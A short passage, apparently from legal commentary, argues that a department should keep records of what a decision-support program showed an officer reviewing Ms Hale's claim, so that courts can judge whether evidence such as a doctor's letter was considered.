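The department should also keep a copy of what the officer saw, including the recommendation and any summary. Otherwise, a court might know that she spent six minutes on the claim without knowing whether the screen mentioned the doctor's letter. If the program has changed since then, it may be impossible to recreate what she saw.

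If the department has none of these records, a strict presumption of regularity would leave Ms Hale to bear the consequences, and the less a department recorded, the harder its refusals would be to challenge. The court would do better to require only modest evidence from her, such as an important letter that the reasons ignore, and then expect the department to explain what the officer did. A department with good records could do this easily. If the officer had opened the letter and written a sentence about why it was not enough, Ms Hale would have little basis for arguing that nobody had considered her claim.
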